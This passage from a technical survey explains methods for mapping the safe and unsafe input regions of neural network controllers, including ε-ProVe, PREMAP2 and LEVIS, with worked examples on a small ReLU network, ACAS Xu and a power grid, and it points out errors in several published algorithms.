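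## Mapping the safe and unsafe parts of the input space, 2023 to 2025

Violation rates can be used to rank networks, but they do not show where the violations are. If a fallback controller is to handle the 3 per cent of a domain on which a network is unsafe, an engineer has to know which inputs those are. From 2023, researchers built tools that divide the whole domain into safe and unsafe parts instead of checking one region at a time. Some prove that every input in a part is safe, while others classify each part from samples.

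### From one region to all of them

Any complete verifier can map a domain if it runs often enough. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, describe an algorithm that puts two questions to the verifier about each box:

1. Does the box contain a violation? If not, the whole box is safe.
2. Does the box contain an input that meets the specification? If not, the whole box consists of violations.

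If both answers are yes, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the questions for each half. The table shows the first four rounds for the small network from the first section, f(x) = 2 − ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x), whose safe set on [−2, 4] is (−1, 3).

| Rounds of halving | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided, per cent | Limits on the violation rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | nothing | 100 | 0 to 100 |
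| 2 | [−0.5, 2.5] | nothing | 50 | 0 to 50 |
| 3 | [−0.5, 2.5] | [−2, −1.25] and [3.25, 4] | 25 | 25 to 50 |
| 4 | [−0.875, 2.875] | [−2, −1.25] and [3.25, 4] | 12.5 | 25 to 37.5 |

Each further round halves the undecided part but never removes it, because the boundaries at −1 and 3 lie one sixth and five sixths of the way across the domain, and repeated halving never cuts at those points. Marzari and colleagues avoid the problem by rounding inputs to a fixed number of decimals, which leaves finitely many. In their example, a network takes two inputs between 0 and 1, and rounding to two decimals gives 10,201 possible input pairs. Of these, 8,951 (87.7 per cent) are violations.

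The computing time rises steeply with the number of inputs. The undecided boxes are those that touch the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With one input the boundary is a few points, but with d inputs it is usually a surface, and halving the sides of all boxes multiplies the number of undecided ones by about 2^(d − 1), which is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and about two million for 22. When Marzari and colleagues tested networks with 64 hidden neurons, the algorithm took between 196 and 234 minutes for two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours for five.

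### Why exact counting is hard

Marzari and colleagues call the underlying problem #DNN-Verification. Given a network f, a condition P on the inputs and a set V of forbidden outputs, the task is to count the inputs x that satisfy P and whose output f(x) lies in V. Dividing this count by the number of inputs that satisfy P gives the violation rate.

They prove that the problem is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp P"). A problem in NP asks whether a solution exists, and the corresponding problem in #P asks how many there are. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in #P, and #P-complete if it also belongs to #P. Counting violations is at least as hard as checking whether any exist, because the count answers both questions.

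The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula as a network, as described in the first section. Each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one input that gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. Counting these inputs is therefore at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments, a known #P-complete problem.

These inputs are isolated points with no volume, so the argument does not directly cover a violation rate measured by volume. It extends to that rate if we drop y₂ and pass each input through a steep ramp, built from two ReLUs, that outputs 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, except in a tiny interval around 0.5. If the formula has v variables, each satisfying assignment then fills almost exactly 1/2ᵛ of the input box. We can therefore get the number of satisfying assignments from the share of the volume with y₁ ≥ 1, if we can compute that share precisely enough.

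### Estimating the rate alone

For larger networks, Marzari and colleagues built CountingProVe, a randomised program that gives a lower bound on the violation rate. It samples violations, cuts the box at their median so that each side contains about half of them, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the box is small enough for an exact count, then doubles that count once for every cut. In the small network, a cut at 1 splits the domain into [−2, 1] and [1, 4], each with violations of total length 1. Doubling that length gives the true total of 2, one third of the domain.

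Uneven cuts can make a single result too high or too low, but the average over all random choices is still the true rate. CountingProVe multiplies each result by 2^(−β) and takes the smallest of t independent results as a lower limit on the violation rate. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. One reduced result is therefore too high with probability at most 2^(−β), and all t are too high with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, that is 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 per cent. Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper limit on the violation rate. The paper claims 99 per cent confidence for the two limits together, but the argument supports only 98.4 per cent because either limit can fail.

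CountingProVe took about four hours for each ACAS Xu network on property φ₂, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. For one of these networks, it placed the violation rate between 0.45 and 5.01 per cent. Plain random sampling is much faster and more precise. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of 0.75 per cent for the same network, estimated from one million random inputs in 0.6 seconds. With that many samples, the estimate for any network is within 0.17 percentage points of the true rate with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

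The Reluplex experiments did not establish how common violations of φ₂ are. In the 32 violating networks that Marzari and colleagues sampled, violations fill between 0.15 and 2.8 per cent of the region.

Random sampling works well here because a small absolute error is good enough, but the estimate gives no location for the violations.

### Accept, reject or split

ε-ProVe, the tool that the same team presented in *Enumerating Safe Regions*, recovers the locations by sampling one box at a time. It keeps the structure of the exact algorithm but replaces the verifier's two answers with a test on random inputs:

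1. Add an output F to the network that is zero or positive exactly when the specification holds.
2. Take a box from the list of unchecked boxes, which at first contains only the whole domain. Draw n random inputs from the box and compute F for each.
3. If F is never negative, accept the box as safe. If F is always negative, reject it as unsafe. Otherwise cut the box in two and add both parts to the list.
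4. Stop when the list is empty or the remaining boxes have reached a minimum size ε. Boxes that are still undecided do not count as safe.

The position of the cut affects how many boxes the tool needs. The best rule that Marzari and colleagues tried puts the cut where it best separates the safe samples from the violating ones. On one ACAS Xu network, this rule gave 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds, while cutting along a randomly chosen input gave 22,853 and took more than four minutes.

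### What an accepted box guarantees

A box can pass the test and still contain violations. Suppose that violations make up more than a share 1 − R of its volume. One random input misses them with a probability below R, and n independent inputs all miss them with a probability below Rⁿ. To have a probability of at least α that this happens in none of m boxes, it is enough that (1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ ≥ α, which gives

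n ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/m)).

For R = 0.995, α = 0.99 and m = 100, n must be at least ln(1 − α^(1/m))/ln(R) = ln(0.0001005)/ln(0.995) = 1,836.5, so each box needs 1,837 samples. This gives a 99 per cent chance that, in every accepted box, violations make up no more than 0.5 per cent of the box. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs, so a box with 22 inputs needs no more samples than a box with two.

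The theorem in the paper sets m to the number of boxes that ε-ProVe returns. That is too few, because each test is another chance to accept an unsafe box by luck. Counting all tested boxes in m corrects this with a modest increase in sampling. With 10,000 tested boxes, each box needs 2,756 samples instead of 1,837.

The allowance of 0.5 per cent is more serious. The small network with the narrow spike has violations in 1/30,000 of the interval [−0.5, 2.5]. A test with 1,837 samples accepts that interval about 94 times in 100, and the guarantee is still correct. The ACAS Xu network with the fewest violations of φ₂ has them in 0.15 per cent of the region, so ε-ProVe could accept the entire region as one box without breaking its guarantee. A smaller allowance needs more samples, about 920,000 per box for 0.001 per cent, and still gives an estimated region rather than a certified one.

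Marzari and colleagues used an exact counting tool to check the 252 boxes accepted for one small network. The tool found violations in two boxes, filling 0.031 per cent of one and 0.049 per cent of the other, and none in the remaining 250. The paper's supplement mistakenly gives the permitted limit as 0.05 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent.

The theorem also gives a lower limit on how much of the safe set the accepted boxes cover. This limit requires 1 − R to be smaller than εᵈ, the volume of the smallest permitted box when all d inputs range from 0 to 1. With R = 0.995 and five inputs, the smallest box must therefore have sides longer than a third of the domain, and the limit on coverage is then zero. Coverage was still high in the experiments, which used 3,500 samples per box, R = 0.995 and α = 0.999. The safe share in the table is an exact count for the networks with two inputs and an estimate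 from a million samples for the others.

| Network | Inputs | Safe, per cent of region | Accepted, per cent of region | Boxes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 335 | 0.4 |
| Small test network | 2 | 44.5 | 43.7 | 251 | 0.3 |
| ACAS Xu, φ₂ | 5 | 99.25 | 97.47 | 2,462 | 26.9 |
| ACAS Xu, φ₂ | 5 | 99.85 | 99.62 | 601 | 4.3 |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 67.6 | 64.7 | 545 | 60.6 |
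| Robot navigation | 22 | 55.9 | 53.0 | 845 | 75.5 |

ε-ProVe covered about 95 per cent of the safe set or more in every case, even with 22 inputs. But the share that it leaves out matters more for a fallback controller. For the first ACAS Xu network, 2.53 per cent of the region remains outside the accepted boxes, although only 0.75 per cent consists of violations. The fallback would have to cover more than three times as much of the region as necessary.

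### Exact preimages

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps to those outputs. The preimage of the acceptable outputs is the safe set, and the preimage of the forbidden outputs is the set of violations. *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) computed preimages exactly by working backwards from the output.

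The method starts from a polytope, a flat-sided set defined by linear inequalities, and works backward through the network's layers. For a linear layer, it substitutes the layer's formula into the inequalities. For a ReLU layer with n neurons, it treats each of the 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons separately, which gives up to 2ⁿ polytopes.

For the small network, this is the hand calculation in the first section. Three of the four patterns give the intervals (−1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 3). The fourth pattern, with both neurons active, occurs for no input. The union of the three intervals is the exact safe set, (−1, 3).

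Some methods follow an aircraft encounter from cell to cell on a grid, and they overestimate the reachable states where a cell allows several advisories. Matoba and Fleuret wanted to improve these methods. On a grid with 40 cells along each of three inputs, at least 5.1 per cent of the cells contained more than one advisory. With 200 cells along each input, the share was still 1 per cent, or about 80,000 cells. If the exact preimage of each advisory (the set of states in which the network gives it) is known, the analysis can apply the advisory to only those states and needs no grid.

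A map can also show faults that a percentage does not. Matoba and Fleuret point to an earlier network that agreed closely with its lookup table but had isolated patches of "strong right" inside an area of "weak right". A pilot could be advised to turn strongly, then weakly, then strongly again as the danger lessened.

They computed preimages for networks much smaller than the ACAS Xu networks. They trained these smaller networks on data from HorizontalCAS, an open-source system that, like ACAS Xu, advises turns. The network whose map they published has three inputs and a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. They fixed one input, the angle between the aircraft, which left two to vary.

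Sixteen neurons have 65,536 patterns, but most of these cannot occur. With two inputs, each neuron in a single hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line, and 16 lines divide a plane into at most 137 pieces. In general, N neurons and d inputs give at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

pieces, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of N. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use this limit to prove that the cost of verifying a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if the number of inputs stays fixed. It grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Deeper networks may have far more pieces for the same number of neurons, so the result gives no such assurance for the six-layer ACAS Xu networks.

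### Keeping the part that a linear bound proves

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska avoided much of this computation in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) by computing polytopes that lie wholly inside the preimage. This under-approximation of the safe set is a certified region because every input in it meets the specification. The method uses the linear bounds from the first section and keeps the part of the box where the bound is positive, even if the bound is not positive on the rest.

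On the whole domain [−2, 4] of the small network, the first neuron receives a value between −3 and 3 and the second a value between −4 and 2. The upper lines are therefore

ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 0.5x + 1 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (4 − x)/3.

Substituting them gives f(x) ≥ x/6 − 5/3. This bound is positive only for x > 10, far outside the domain, so it certifies no part of the unsplit domain.

The first split is at x = 1, where the first neuron switches on. To the right of 1, the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, so the bound equals f(x) = 3 − x. To the left of 1, the first neuron is inactive and the second receives a value between −1 and 2, which gives ReLU(−x) ≤ 2(1 − x)/3 and so f(x) ≥ 4x/3 + 2/3. The table also shows the effect of a second split at 0, where the second neuron switches.

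| Piece | Lower bound on f | Part with a positive bound |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, 4] | x/6 − 5/3 | none |
| [−2, 1] | 4x/3 + 2/3 | (−0.5, 1] |
| [1, 4] | 3 − x | [1, 3) |
| [−2, 0] | 2x + 2 | (−1, 0] |
| [0, 1] | 2 | [0, 1] |

After one split, the certified region is (−0.5, 3), which covers 87.5 per cent of the safe set. An ordinary verifier would certify neither half, because both contain violations. The second split removes the remaining uncertainty about the neurons, and the certified region becomes the whole safe set, (−1, 3). The boxes in the first table of this section never match the safe set exactly, because a box has to be safe throughout, whereas a polytope can end wherever the bound crosses zero.

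On larger networks, the method stops long before it has fixed every neuron. *PREMAP* (2024) and its 2025 successor, PREMAP2, follow these steps:

1. Compute linear bounds on the whole domain and keep the part that they prove safe.
2. Estimate from samples how much of the safe set the polytopes cover, and stop if coverage has reached a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise pick the piece with the largest uncovered volume and split it, either along an input or by fixing a neuron as active or inactive.
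4. Compute new bounds on both parts and return to the second step.

The tools also adjust the slopes α of the lower lines while computing the bounds. They choose slopes to make the certified part as large as possible, whereas an ordinary verifier chooses them to raise the minimum of the bound over the box. Sampling guides this choice and measures the coverage. The proofs do not depend on the samples, so an unlucky sample may make the region smaller than necessary or its reported coverage wrong, but it cannot put a violation into the region. A user can stop the program at any time and keep the region found so far.

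### Certifying everything outside the violations

If a set is proven to contain all violations in the domain, the rest of the domain is certified safe. On the piece [−2, 1] of the small network, f is at least 4x/3 + 2/3, so a violation is possible only where this bound is zero or negative. All violations in the piece therefore lie in [−2, −0.5], and (−0.5, 1] is certified, as before.

Kotha and colleagues computed such over-approximations in 2023 with a tool called INVPROP. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues compared INVPROP with their own program, PREMAP2, on a network with two inputs that separates ordinary data from outliers. INVPROP took 12 seconds on a GPU to enclose the set of inputs that the network classifies as ordinary in a region 1.14 times as large as the set. Any input outside that region is certain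 to be classified as an outlier. PREMAP2 reached a ratio of 1.1 in 2.9 seconds on a CPU. In another 6.9 seconds it found an under-approximation covering 90 per cent of the set, and any input inside this smaller region is certain to be classified as ordinary.

How good a result looks depends on whether a tool encloses the violations or fills the safe set. When violations are rare, even a loose enclosure can certify most of the safe set. Suppose a network chooses a forbidden action in 10 per cent of a region, and a tool encloses those inputs in a set 1.25 times as large. That set takes up 12.5 per cent of the region, so the other 87.5 per cent is certified, which is 97 per cent of the safe set. If the network chose the action in half of the region, the same ratio would certify only 75 per cent of the safe set. If it chose the action in 80 per cent, the enclosing set could be the entire region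 and certify nothing.

### Coverage, time and the number of inputs

The 2023 experiments compared under-approximations with exact preimages on nine small versions of the VerticalCAS networks, each with one hidden layer of 21 neurons. With the intruder's vertical speed fixed, the networks had three free inputs. The limit above is 1,562 pieces for such a network. The exact preimages had 131 polytopes on average, and the under-approximations had 12. Each under-approximation took less than 20 seconds to compute, and the method was on average 564 times as fast as the exact one.

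Björklund and colleagues compared PREMAP and PREMAP2 on five control tasks, with a ten-minute limit. In each task, the tools had to map the inputs for which the network chooses a particular action, such as pushing a cart to the left. They stopped at 90 per cent coverage in the first two tasks and 75 per cent in the others. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Task | Free inputs | PREMAP: coverage, per cent | PREMAP: seconds | PREMAP2: coverage, per cent | PREMAP2: seconds |
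|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a vehicle | 2 | 91.5 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3 | 90.5 | 3.9 | 96.4 | 0.8 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 26.6 | 600 | 77.6 | 21 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 48.8 | 600 | 75.0 | 30 |
| Rejoining an aircraft formation | 8 | 0.0 | 600 | 46.5 | 596 |

Most of PREMAP2's advantage comes from choosing better neurons to split. PREMAP favoured neurons that divide the samples evenly, whereas PREMAP2 favours those with the loosest bounds. The comparison makes PREMAP look weaker than it is on the pole and formation tasks, because both programs had to split on neurons, and Björklund and colleagues note that splitting the inputs may suit those tasks better.

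Over-approximations were much faster to compute. On every task, PREMAP2 took at most about three seconds to enclose the inputs for the chosen action in a set no more than 1.25 times as large. On the formation task it took 2.1 seconds, while an under-approximation still covered less than half of the same inputs after ten minutes. An engineer who wants to rule out an action is therefore better off enclosing the inputs that lead to it, especially if they are rare.

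The difficulty does not depend only on the number of inputs. Björklund and colleagues also tested traffic sign classifiers, letting the pixels in a square or rectangular patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels take any colours, which varied between 27 and 108 inputs at three colour values per pixel. In 85 per cent of the tests on a fully connected network, PREMAP2 certified at least 90 per cent of the patches that leave the answer unchanged. On a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across the image, it did so in 70 per cent of the tests. The original PREMAP reached this level in 50 and 36 per cent of the tests respectively, and ProbSpec, which splits only the inputs, in 29 and 13 per cent.

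These problems have far more inputs than the formation task but are often easier, because most small patches do not change the network's answer. The safe set therefore fills nearly the whole region, so a few linear bounds can cover most of it. The safe set has a more complicated boundary when a controller has to switch between actions within the region.

### An estimate or a proof

The experiments with ε-ProVe and PREMAP2 share no network, so they allow only a rough comparison.

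| | ε-ProVe | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | estimated region | certified region |
| Guarantee | with probability α, violations fill at most a share 1 − R of each accepted box | every input in the region meets the specification |
| Shape of the pieces | boxes | polytopes |
| Requirement for the network | anyone who can run it can sample it | straight lines must be able to enclose each layer |
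| Two inputs | 98 to 99 per cent coverage in under half a second | full coverage in 0.2 seconds |
| More inputs | about 95 per cent coverage with 22 inputs in about a minute | 47 to 75 per cent coverage with eight inputs in half a minute to ten minutes |

A proof takes no longer than an estimate when the network has two inputs, so there is little reason to accept the estimate. Sampling gave higher coverage in these tests when there were more inputs, but the region it returns may contain violations. Both tools map a whole domain, unlike the methods that grow a certified ball around a single input point.

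An estimated map is enough for developers who want to know where a network needs more training, because a missed violation only makes the training less efficient. But if a shield lets the network act unchecked wherever the map shows it to be safe, a single missed violation can cause an accident. An allowance of 0.5 per cent by volume does not limit how often the machine encounters a violation.

Developers can also combine the two methods by using ε-ProVe to propose boxes and a verifier to prove them safe. The check of the small test network's 252 boxes was in effect a test of this approach, since an engineer could have kept the 250 boxes without violations as a certified region and split or discarded the other two. The verifier only has to check boxes that are probably safe, instead of searching the whole domain for them. The proofs may still take much longer than the sampling, but if the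 verifier runs out of time on a box, the only result is a smaller certified region.

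## Searching for the largest certified balls, 2024 to 2025

A ball is much simpler than the maps in the previous section, which can have thousands of pieces. It contains every input within a certain distance, the radius, of a centre, so a controller can check whether a sensor reading lies inside by calculating one distance. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to search for large certified balls, starting from a single input known to be safe. LEVIS-α moves a ball around until it finds a position where the ball can be large. LEVIS-β collects many balls to cover as much of the safe set as possible.

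### The nearest violation

Both searches repeatedly solve one optimisation problem. For a centre c that meets the specification f(x) > 0, the problem is to

minimise ‖x − c‖ subject to f(x) ≤ 0,

where ‖x − c‖ is the distance between x and c. The ReLUs enter through the same mixed-integer encoding as before, but the violation is now a constraint and its distance from the centre is the objective.

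If x* is the solution, the radius is r = ‖x* − c‖. Every input at a distance less than r from c meets the specification, because x* is the violation nearest to c. The ball excludes its surface, where x* lies. For the small network from the first section, f(x) = 2 − ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x), the violations are the inputs with x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 3. With the centre at c = 0, the nearest violation is x* = −1, so the radius is 1 and the certified ball is (−1, 1).

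Before LEVIS, *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) had already used mixed-integer programs to compute the largest regions that a power-system network classifies in the same way. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, used a different method, an algorithm called GeoCert, to find the largest ball around a fixed centre. GeoCert starts in the linear piece of the network that contains the centre and lists the sides of that piece by their distance from the centre. It repeatedly takes the nearest side on the list. If the specification fails at that side, the search stops; otherwise the algorithm crosses into the next piece and adds its sides to the list.

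In the small network, GeoCert starts from the centre 0.5 in the piece [0, 1], whose ends are both 0.5 away. It crosses both and finds the edges of the safe set at −1 and 3, which are 1.5 and 2.5 away. The radius is the smaller distance, 1.5. At every stage, the distance to the nearest side on the list is a certified radius, so a user can stop early and still have a valid, smaller ball. If a search instead looks for violations, any violation it finds gives an upper limit on the radius, but only the nearest one gives a certified ball.

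### A power grid with three loads

Chehade and colleagues tested their method on a standard nine-bus model of a power grid. The network takes the demand at three loads, normally 125, 90 and 100 MW, and predicts the cheapest outputs for three generators. The specification requires each output to stay within its generator's limits, which are 30 to 100 MW for two generators and 60 to 200 MW for the third. The training and test data were 1,000 solved cases in which the demands varied by up to 10 per cent. The method finds how far demand can move before any output goes outside its limits, whereas earlier guarantees for power grids gave the worst overload within a fixed set of demands.

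The largest certified ball depends on the norm, which can be the largest absolute change in any one load (ℓ∞), the straight-line distance (ℓ2) or the sum of the three absolute changes (ℓ1). All the balls below are centred on the normal demands, and their volumes can be calculated from their radii.

| Norm | Shape | Exact radius, MW | Radius from a Lipschitz bound, MW | Volume of exact ball, MW³ |
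|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | cube | 16.24 | 4.52 | 34,000 |
| ℓ2 | sphere | 28.12 | 12.88 | 93,000 |
| ℓ1 | octahedron | 47.28 | 4.80 | 141,000 |

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the network's output can change. It is computed by multiplying the largest possible growth in each layer, which takes almost no computation but can give a very loose bound. In the small network, changing the input by 1 changes each neuron's input by 1, and the output layer can turn that into a change of up to 1 + 2 = 3. At the centre 1 the output is 2, so the nearest violation is at least 2/3 away. The true distance is 2. The estimate of 2/3 is too low because the Lipschitz bound adds the effects of two neurons that are never active together.

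The exact radii are between 2.2 and 9.9 times as large as those from the Lipschitz bound. The first version of *LEVIS* (Chehade, Bell and colleagues, 2024) reported the same exact radii but Lipschitz radii of 6.39, 18.22 and 6.79, which made the greatest improvement seven-fold. The apparent gain grew because all three Lipschitz radii in the later version are smaller by a factor of √2.

The training data covered changes of up to 12.5, 9 and 10 MW in the three loads. The exact cube contains this whole range, so the network stays within the generator limits for every combination of demands in that range. The Lipschitz cube covers only 8 per cent of the range.

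The radii are close to the ratio 1 : √3 : 3, as they would be for a flat boundary if all three loads counted equally. The most likely explanation is that the network first breaks a limit when total demand is about 48 MW, or 15 per cent, away from its normal value of 315 MW. The training data only covered deviations of up to 31.5 MW.

The specification covers only the generators' limits and does not require supply to match demand, so a network that always predicted 65, 130 and 65 MW would have a certified ball of infinite radius.

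### What the norm changes

By the paper's own numbers, the ℓ∞ ball has the smallest radius and the smallest volume of the three, although the paper calls it the largest. In three dimensions, an ℓ∞ ball (a cube) has six times the volume of an ℓ1 ball (an octahedron) of the same radius, so radii in different norms are a poor measure of relative size. All three certificates hold at once, so an engineer can use the union of the balls.

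Despite its smaller volume, the ℓ∞ ball is often the most convenient for control because it is a box, which ordinary verifiers accept as an input region. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms also keep the nearest-violation program linear apart from its binary variables. The ℓ2 norm makes the objective quadratic, which requires a solver that can handle quadratic objectives.

Whatever the norm, the inputs need comparable units. Three loads in megawatts already have them. For ACAS Xu, a ball that treats one foot of distance like one radian of angle would be useless, because the angles would limit its radius to a few feet of distance. The designer has to rescale the inputs first, and the scale determines the shape of the ball.

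### LEVIS-α: moving towards the middle

A ball around a badly chosen centre can be small even if the safe set is large. LEVIS-α therefore looks for violations on opposite sides of the centre and moves the centre between them. As the text of the paper describes it, one pass has the following steps for a network with d inputs:

1. Find the nearest violation b₁ and the radius r.
2. Go from b₁ through the centre and out the other side, and find the first violation b₂ in that direction.
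3. Choose a direction at right angles and find the first violation both ways along it. Repeat this until there are d pairs of opposite points.
4. Move the centre to the average of all 2d points.

The search ends when the radius hardly changes from one pass to the next. In the small network, the first pass starts at 0 with radius 1. The nearest violation is at −1 and the one on the opposite side is at 3, so the centre moves to 1. Both violations are then 2 away, and the ball (−1, 3) is the whole safe set. The next pass does not change the ball, so the search ends.

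Finding a violation in a given direction takes a variant of the nearest-violation program. Let v point from a known violation towards the centre, and let q be perpendicular to v. The program then adds the condition

x = c + k·(v·cos θ + q·sin θ), with k > 0.

An angle θ of 0° points to the side opposite the known violation, and 90° points at right angles to that direction. Once v, q and θ are fixed, only k can vary.

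As the number of inputs, d, grows, each pass solves more programs and improves the centre less. If the safe set is a box and the directions follow its sides, each pass moves the centre 1/d of the way to the middle. With three inputs, a pass solves six programs and moves the centre a third of the way. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, it solves 1,568 programs and moves the centre about 0.1% of the way. Chehade and colleagues recommend LEVIS-α for small, bounded safe sets.

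### The published listing

The step-by-step listing of LEVIS-α in the 2025 paper does not carry out this procedure. It looks for b₂ at 90° to b₁ instead of at 0°, so b₁ never gets an opposite point. With three inputs, b₄ is opposite b₂ and b₆ is opposite b₄, so b₆ is the same point as b₂.

An example with two inputs shows the effect. The safe set is the square in which both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the search starts at (0, 0), which is already the best centre. If b₁ is (1, 0), the listing gives b₂ = (0, 1) and b₄ = (0, −1), and b₃ repeats one of them. The average of all four is (0.25, 0.25) or (0.25, −0.25), so the centre moves away from (0, 0) and the true radius falls from 1 to 0.75. With proper pairs, the centre would have stayed at (0, 0).

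The stopping rule has a more serious fault. The loop continues while r differs from the previous radius, but its last step sets the previous radius to r, so the loop always ends after one pass. It then returns the new centre with the old centre's radius. In the square, the result is a ball of radius 1 around (0.25, 0.25), which extends to 1.25 and so contains violations. A user who followed the listing exactly could therefore get an unsafe region that looks certified.

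The 2024 listing pairs the points correctly but has the same stopping rule. With the small network, it would stop at centre 1 with radius 1, which is safe but only half the available radius. The experiments must have used a different program, because the paper plots the radius over many passes. A simple repair is to save the old radius before computing the new one, and to return the centre for which the last radius was computed.

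### Where the search comes to rest

Even a corrected program may not find the largest ball. The main theorem in the 2025 paper states that, for any bounded safe set, LEVIS-α converges to a ball that touches the boundary at two nearly opposite points. The proof in the appendix covers only convex sets, meaning sets that contain the line segment between any two of their points. Chehade and colleagues acknowledge after the proof that the search may oscillate for ever between two areas joined by a bottleneck, but they conjecture that this is rare.

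The search can also settle in the bottleneck. This happens in a dumbbell-shaped safe set made of two 4-by-4 squares joined by a neck 4 long and 1 wide. At the middle of the neck, the nearest violations are 0.5 away on either side, and the far walls of the two squares are each 6 away. These four points average to the middle of the neck, so the centre stays there. From anywhere else in the neck, each pass halves the distance to this point. The final ball touches the boundary at two opposite points, as the theorem guarantees, but its radius is 0.5, while each square could hold a ball of radius 2.

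For a convex set and straight-line distance, a ball that touches the boundary at two opposite points is the largest the set can contain, because the boundary must be parallel at those points and no larger ball fits between two parallel planes. But many convex sets contain no such ball. A triangle, for example, has no parallel sides, so LEVIS-α has no stopping point in one.

The largest circle inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) has its centre at (1, 1) and a radius of 1. If LEVIS-α starts at that centre and picks (1, 0) as the nearest violation, the opposite point is (1, 2.67), and the pair at right angles is (0, 1) and (2.25, 1). The search then moves to the average of these four points, about (1.06, 1.17), where the largest circle has a radius of only 0.85. Because the search has moved away from the best position, the theorem fails even in the convex case, which the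 proof in the appendix is meant to cover. Jordan and colleagues mention that a single linear program finds the largest ball in a convex set whose flat sides are known. A developer with a polytope map of the safe set can therefore compute the largest ball in each polytope directly.

The resulting ball is still safe, as long as its radius was certified for its centre. A user can run the search from several starting points and keep the largest ball found across all passes.

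In the power-grid experiment, the radius settled to a fixed value over five random runs per norm. The 2024 paper reports that this value is 3 to 9 times the radii from the fixed centre and the Lipschitz bound. A factor of three over the fixed centre is barely plausible, because the three generators together can supply only 120 to 400 MW and supply equals demand in this model of the grid. A cube of radius r covers a range of 6r in total demand, so its radius can be at most 46.7 MW, while three times the fixed-centre radius of 16.24 MW is 48.7 MW. The other two norms lead to the same conclusion. Either the factor of three refers only to the Lipschitz bound, or the network no longer balances supply and demand so far from its training data.

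### LEVIS-β: collecting balls

LEVIS-β keeps every ball it finds. After computing a ball with radius r around c, it searches for violations in other directions and places a new centre 99 per cent of the way from c to the ball's surface. The new centre must be safe because it lies in a certified ball. The program then computes the violation nearest to this centre and repeats the process.

If the search moves right, three balls cover the small network's whole safe set. The first is (−1, 1), centred at 0. The second has centre 0.99 and radius 1.99, which gives (−1, 2.98). The third has centre about 2.96 and radius 0.04, and reaches 3. Unlike a single ball, a union of balls can follow a safe set around corners, and it would fill both ends of the dumbbell if the search went far enough. The search can't reach a part of the safe set that is separate from the one where it started unless someone supplies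 a starting point there.

The 2024 version placed the new centre outside the old ball, halfway between its surface and the first violation in the search direction. That centre is safe too, because no violation comes before it on the line. But the listing used the distance from the new centre to that violation as the new radius, although another violation may be nearer. In the dumbbell, starting from the middle of the neck, it would place a ball of radius 2.75 in one of the squares, where the nearest violation is 1.35 away. The 2025 listing avoids this error by solving the nearest-violation program again for each centre.

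On the power grid, LEVIS-β found 52 balls. The largest had a radius of 23.58 MW, the median was 0.42 MW, and three quarters had a radius of at most 2.46 MW. The small balls lay near the boundary of the safe set. They add very little to the certified region, because with three inputs, volume grows with the cube of the radius. The 39 smallest balls together have less than 5 per cent of the volume of the largest one. Both versions of the paper report the same 52 radii, although the rule for placing and measuring balls changed between them. If the radii were computed with the 2024 rule, some of the balls may be too large.

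### A faster solver that can overestimate the radius

Every ball requires at least one mixed-integer program, and with hundreds of neurons these become slow. Chehade and colleagues propose a faster solver that does without most of the binary variables. For a neuron that receives z, it introduces two numbers p and q with

z = p − q, ReLU(z) = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p·q = 0.

The last condition, called a complementarity constraint, forces at least one of p and q to be zero. The neuron is active when p is positive and inactive when q is positive. This reproduces the ReLU exactly. In practice, the solver allows p·q to be as large as 0.00001 because it has trouble with an exact zero.

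The method first uses a nonlinear solver to find a nearby violation and records which neurons are active, inactive or exactly on the edge there, where being on the edge means that p and q are both zero. It then improves the solution with a small mixed-integer program that has binary variables only for the neurons on the edge. All other neurons keep their recorded state.

The weakness is in the first stage, where the nonlinear solver may stop at a violation that is not the nearest. The solver moves step by step towards a better solution and stops when no small change helps. In the small network with centre 0.5, the nearest violation is −1, at a distance of 1.5, but a solver that starts on the right will stop at 3, at a distance of 2.5. There the first neuron is active, the second is inactive and neither is on the edge between the two. This leaves the second stage with no binary variables,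 so it can only search where x is at least 1, and it confirms 3 as the answer. The resulting ball, (−2, 3), contains every violation between −2 and −1.

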